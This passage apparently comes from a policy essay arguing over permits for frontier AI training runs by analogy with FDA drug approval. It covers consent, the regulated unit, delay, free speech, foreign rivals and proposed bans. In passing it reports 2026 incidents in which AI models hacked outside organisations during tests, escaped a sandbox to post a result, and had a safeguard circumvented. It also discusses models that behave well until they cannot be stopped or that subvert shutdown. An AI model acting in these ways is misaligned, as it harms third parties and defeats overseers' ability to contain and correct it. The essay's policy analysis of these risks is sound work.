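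Consent is the largest gap. A developer can ask its employees and paid testers to accept some risk, but not the owners of the computers a model might break into, because nobody knows in advance who they are. The organisations that AI models hacked during tests in 2026 had not agreed to take part.

A dangerous training run should require a regulator's written approval, as emergency research on patients who cannot consent requires the FDA's. The regulator should also judge the run by its risk to outsiders.

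Public hearings, like those for reactors, could give people a say without asking each of them individually. They would work less well for a training run whose details are commercial secrets or useful to hackers. The government could publish its decision and the standard it used while keeping the security plan confidential. Elected legislators could also set the maximum acceptable risk, and the regulator would then judge whether a particular run stays within it.

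None of this obtains consent from people in other countries. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's framework gives African governments no voice in the body that would decide which models reach their markets. They would also have no say over training runs, although an escaped model could reach their computers. WHO's guidance on gene drives has the same problem, because mosquitoes can cross borders.

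### Whether there is a product to approve

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation, applied simply, would suit frontier AI. A drug is an identifiable molecule made by an identifiable company, whereas a model changes throughout training, and other companies may later retrain it or connect it to new tools. A regulator that approved the original model may then know little about what people are using.

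Their own paper provides part of the reply, noting that drug law helped to create the unit it regulates by defining terms like "investigational new drug". An AI law could define its unit as a particular checkpoint, with stated tools, in a stated setting, and require a new decision when any of these changes substantially. The problem is also less severe for a permit to train than for approval of everything people might later build with the model, because the developer usually controls the whole training run. Contractors can still complicate this, as Meta found when an outside firm's test went wrong.

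Their concern about unknown harms is harder to answer. Drug reviewers cannot foresee every harm, but they know where to look for likely ones. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have good measurements of liver damage and its probability. Reviewers of AI often have neither a full list of harms nor a way to assign them probabilities. The accidents of 2026 added some items to the list, such as a model escaping a sandbox to post a result. A regulator can also limit what a model can reach without knowing exactly what it might do there, but a progression rule can only test for harms that somebody has thought of.

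Carpenter and Ezell also note that the risks of AI could be transmissible. Vaccines and other biological products can carry transmissible risks too, but infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs. A model that copied itself to outside computers might spread before anyone knew what to look for. To guard against this, a permit would have to require strong containment from the start.

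Some of the conditions that help drug regulation also exist in AI. Carpenter and Ezell explain that even a profitable drug company behaves well in front of the FDA because it will need approval for its next product. AI companies release models more often than drug companies release drugs, so they would have the same incentive. There are also few frontier developers, which makes them easier to watch. But an AI company could use a secret model to improve its own software for months, whereas a drug company can hardly sell a medicine without doctors and insurers noticing.

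### Approval on the evidence of tests

Another objection is that nobody can predict from tests how a model will behave later, so an approval based on them would be worthless or misleading. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that Amodei's proposal would let companies continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams.

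Daniel Ho of Stanford makes a milder version of the objection. He and two colleagues wrote that testing before deployment alone "cannot identify all AI risks", and he wants companies to report harmful events afterwards, as drug companies do. Such reports would help with failures that appear gradually, but they would do little about the failure that most worries Westover and Sheffield, in which a model behaves well until it can no longer be stopped.

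A permit could avoid some of the false reassurance if, like permission for a first drug trial, it meant only that a regulator had examined the containment, knew of no unreasonable danger in the next stage of training, and would review it again when that stage ended. The company might still advertise the permit as proof of safety, so its terms should forbid that, as the IND rules do for unapproved drugs.

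But narrowing the claim does not make a weak test of it more reliable. If evaluators cannot distinguish a safe checkpoint from a dangerous one, a regulator who uses their results will often decide wrongly, so it would have to either refuse the run or rely on containment that does not depend on the model behaving well.

Amodei used to think detailed legislation was premature for a related reason. In a June essay, he explained that laws written ahead of the evidence risked creating "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their practices, so that later rules could use what people had learned. Starting with disclosure was sensible, and the accidents since July supply some of the evidence, though they are better evidence about which safeguards fail than about which abilities will appear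 next.

### Delay, incumbents and political control

Training would be very slow if a regulator applied the FDA's procedure to every checkpoint. A 90-day run with ten 30-day reviews would take 390 days if training stopped during each review. Expensive computers would be idle for 300 of those days, unless the company had other work for them.

Drug investigators do not have to wait thirty days each time they raise the dose. A training permit could likewise cover several checkpoints in advance and require a full review only if results fell outside agreed limits. Officials or independent evaluators would need access to the results as they came in. This would save time, but the process would depend more on the company's forecasts and the agreed limits.

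Small companies fear that the leading developers will write rules no one else can afford to follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports this complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He also objected that Amodei, who wrote at length about aligning AI, said nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

High thresholds partly address the complaint about small companies, because a start-up would not need a permit to fine-tune a small model. To count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, a company must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Anthropic's proposed framework would also apply only to developers of very large models, with either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending, according to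 Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The worry that permits would favor incumbents is stronger for a challenger large enough to cross the threshold. Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, the first applicants would help write the certification basis for their own models, and a regulator would naturally reuse that work for later applicants. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on an industry having few firms. If so, the concentration that critics fear would also make the scheme easier to run, and a regulator might come to prefer having few firms.

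Political control is a more immediate concern, because the US government has already forced a company to shut down models. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide for two to three weeks. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials could now use export controls against any company that became "inconvenient".

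That is a good argument for limiting officials' discretion, but not necessarily for having no permit. The Commerce Department acted without a published standard for safe models. A law could require it to publish the standard in advance, give its reasons and answer appeals. Hassabis's plan would offer some of that predictability, but TechCentral notes that it would leave the export-control powers in place. A permit law that also left those powers in place would give officials a second way to stop a company.

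Anthropic's draft goes to the other extreme by letting only a judge act. Hashim thinks Anthropic is trying to protect itself from a capricious government. A compromise might let an agency order a short emergency pause on its own but require a court to approve a longer one.

Critics of permits may prefer to let people sue after a model has injured them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has floated a bill to make such suits easier. Liability can coexist with permits, as it does for drugs, and it gives companies a reason to be careful about harms that permits overlook. But liability is a poor substitute for permits when the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

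### Free speech and the power of agencies

Software is partly a form of expression, so a company might argue that requiring a permit to train amounts to requiring a licence to speak. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, but it shows how the argument could go.

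The Supreme Court allows prior restraints on speech only in narrow circumstances. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it held that a state board that wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove its case. If judges treated models like films, a permit that put the burden of proof on the developer would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Anthropic's draft would be less vulnerable because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge.

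Releasing a model's weights resembles publishing a film much more than training the model does. During a training run, computers adjust billions of numbers that nobody has written and few people could interpret. The government would be concerned with the model's ability to break into computers, not with its opinions. Courts generally give the government more leeway when a law regulates conduct and restricts speech only incidentally. They have not settled how this applies to training, but a permit based on containment and weapons-related abilities would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than one also based on whether the model might say offensive things.

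Congress would also have to grant the power explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The Atomic Energy Commission won the Fermi 1 case partly because the Court respected its long-standing view of what it had to find before allowing construction. An AI agency working under an equally vague law could not count on the same respect.

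A statute that required only "adequate safety" before training would leave a judge to decide whether missing evidence justified refusing a permit. Congress could avoid that by copying the FDA's rule and making insufficient information a ground for refusal in itself. It could also set separate standards for starting a training run, continuing it and deploying the model.

Another problem with Hassabis's standards body is that it would be private. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred Finra, the body he modelled it on, from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private body could probably test models, but a government agency should make or review any decision to stop a model.

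States might act if Congress does not, but several federal proposals would restrict them. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Hashim reports that the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. A weak federal permit could therefore leave the public with less protection than no federal permit.

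### Rivals abroad

A US permit would not bind a developer in China. If American companies waited for permission and Chinese ones did not, the most dangerous models might come from China instead. Amodei says he opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

How much a delay would matter depends on how far ahead American companies are. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day delay would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead, and several such delays could use up all of it. But Amodei's proposed wait would set a company back by less than 90 days, because the company could keep training and selling models while it kept the newest one out of research on its successors.

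A permit can also protect American companies' lead. A rival that steals the weights of an American model gets the benefit of the training run without paying for it. If the permit required companies to have security for their weights in place before training, it might delay such rivals more than it delays the developers. This would not help with models whose weights American companies publish, since anyone can copy them.

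The US government has some influence over foreign companies that want American customers. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model in the US market, including foreign ones. That would give a Chinese company a reason to submit its finished models, but it would not give American inspectors access to the company's data centres during training. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, releases models openly, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

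An agreement between the United States and China on training would be better than either country acting alone, but it would need a way to verify compliance. Amodei supports coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips, and he welcomed a new hotline for reporting AI incidents. Governments can use a hotline to warn each other about accidents, but it gives neither side a reason to delay a training run.

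### Whether slowing down is enough

Other critics think these permits would allow too much. Sanders compared AI development to driving towards a cliff and said the driver should brake rather than "ease up on the gas pedal". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the waits in Amodei's proposal "too fast" and said none of Amodei's policies would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

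A 60-day wait could still allow six generations a year, which is some support for Yoon. An agency could extend the wait, but it would need a reason it could defend against a powerful company and perhaps in court. A stricter rule than a fixed wait would keep a model out of research until staff had finished specified tests, so a slow or inconclusive investigation would not count as a pass.

With a ban, officials don't have to choose a waiting period, but they face a similar circular problem. To enforce a ban on models that can subvert a shutdown command, they have to know which models can do it, and the clearest evidence comes from a model that already exists. To stop a training run before that point, they would have to use a rougher measure, such as computation or perplexity. They would also need to track computing power and inspect companies, as they would under a permit.

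There would be disputes from the start over which models the bill covers. Sanders's summary lists carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities the new department would make companies remove. Models from several companies carried out such attacks in 2026, so the bill might apply to models already in use as well as to a future superintelligence. It is also hard to verify by testing that a company has removed a capability.

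A ban could still be right despite these problems. If the danger is great enough and nobody can contain the test, refusing is the cautious choice, as the scientists who opposed mirror bacteria concluded. But those scientists were asking people not to start, whereas Sanders and Casar would have to stop companies that have already spent many billions of dollars and have competitors abroad.

Bullock liked much of Amodei's essay but did not believe that Anthropic would lobby for its proposals. He pointed out that the only federal bill the company had supported was its own weak draft. Amodei has promised to make legislation one of his top priorities, and Anthropic's response to a strong bill would show better than another essay whether he is keeping that promise.

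Such a bill may come soon. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive his ban then. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Sriram Krishnan, who was his senior adviser on AI until June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI". If Trump vetoed a permit law, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.
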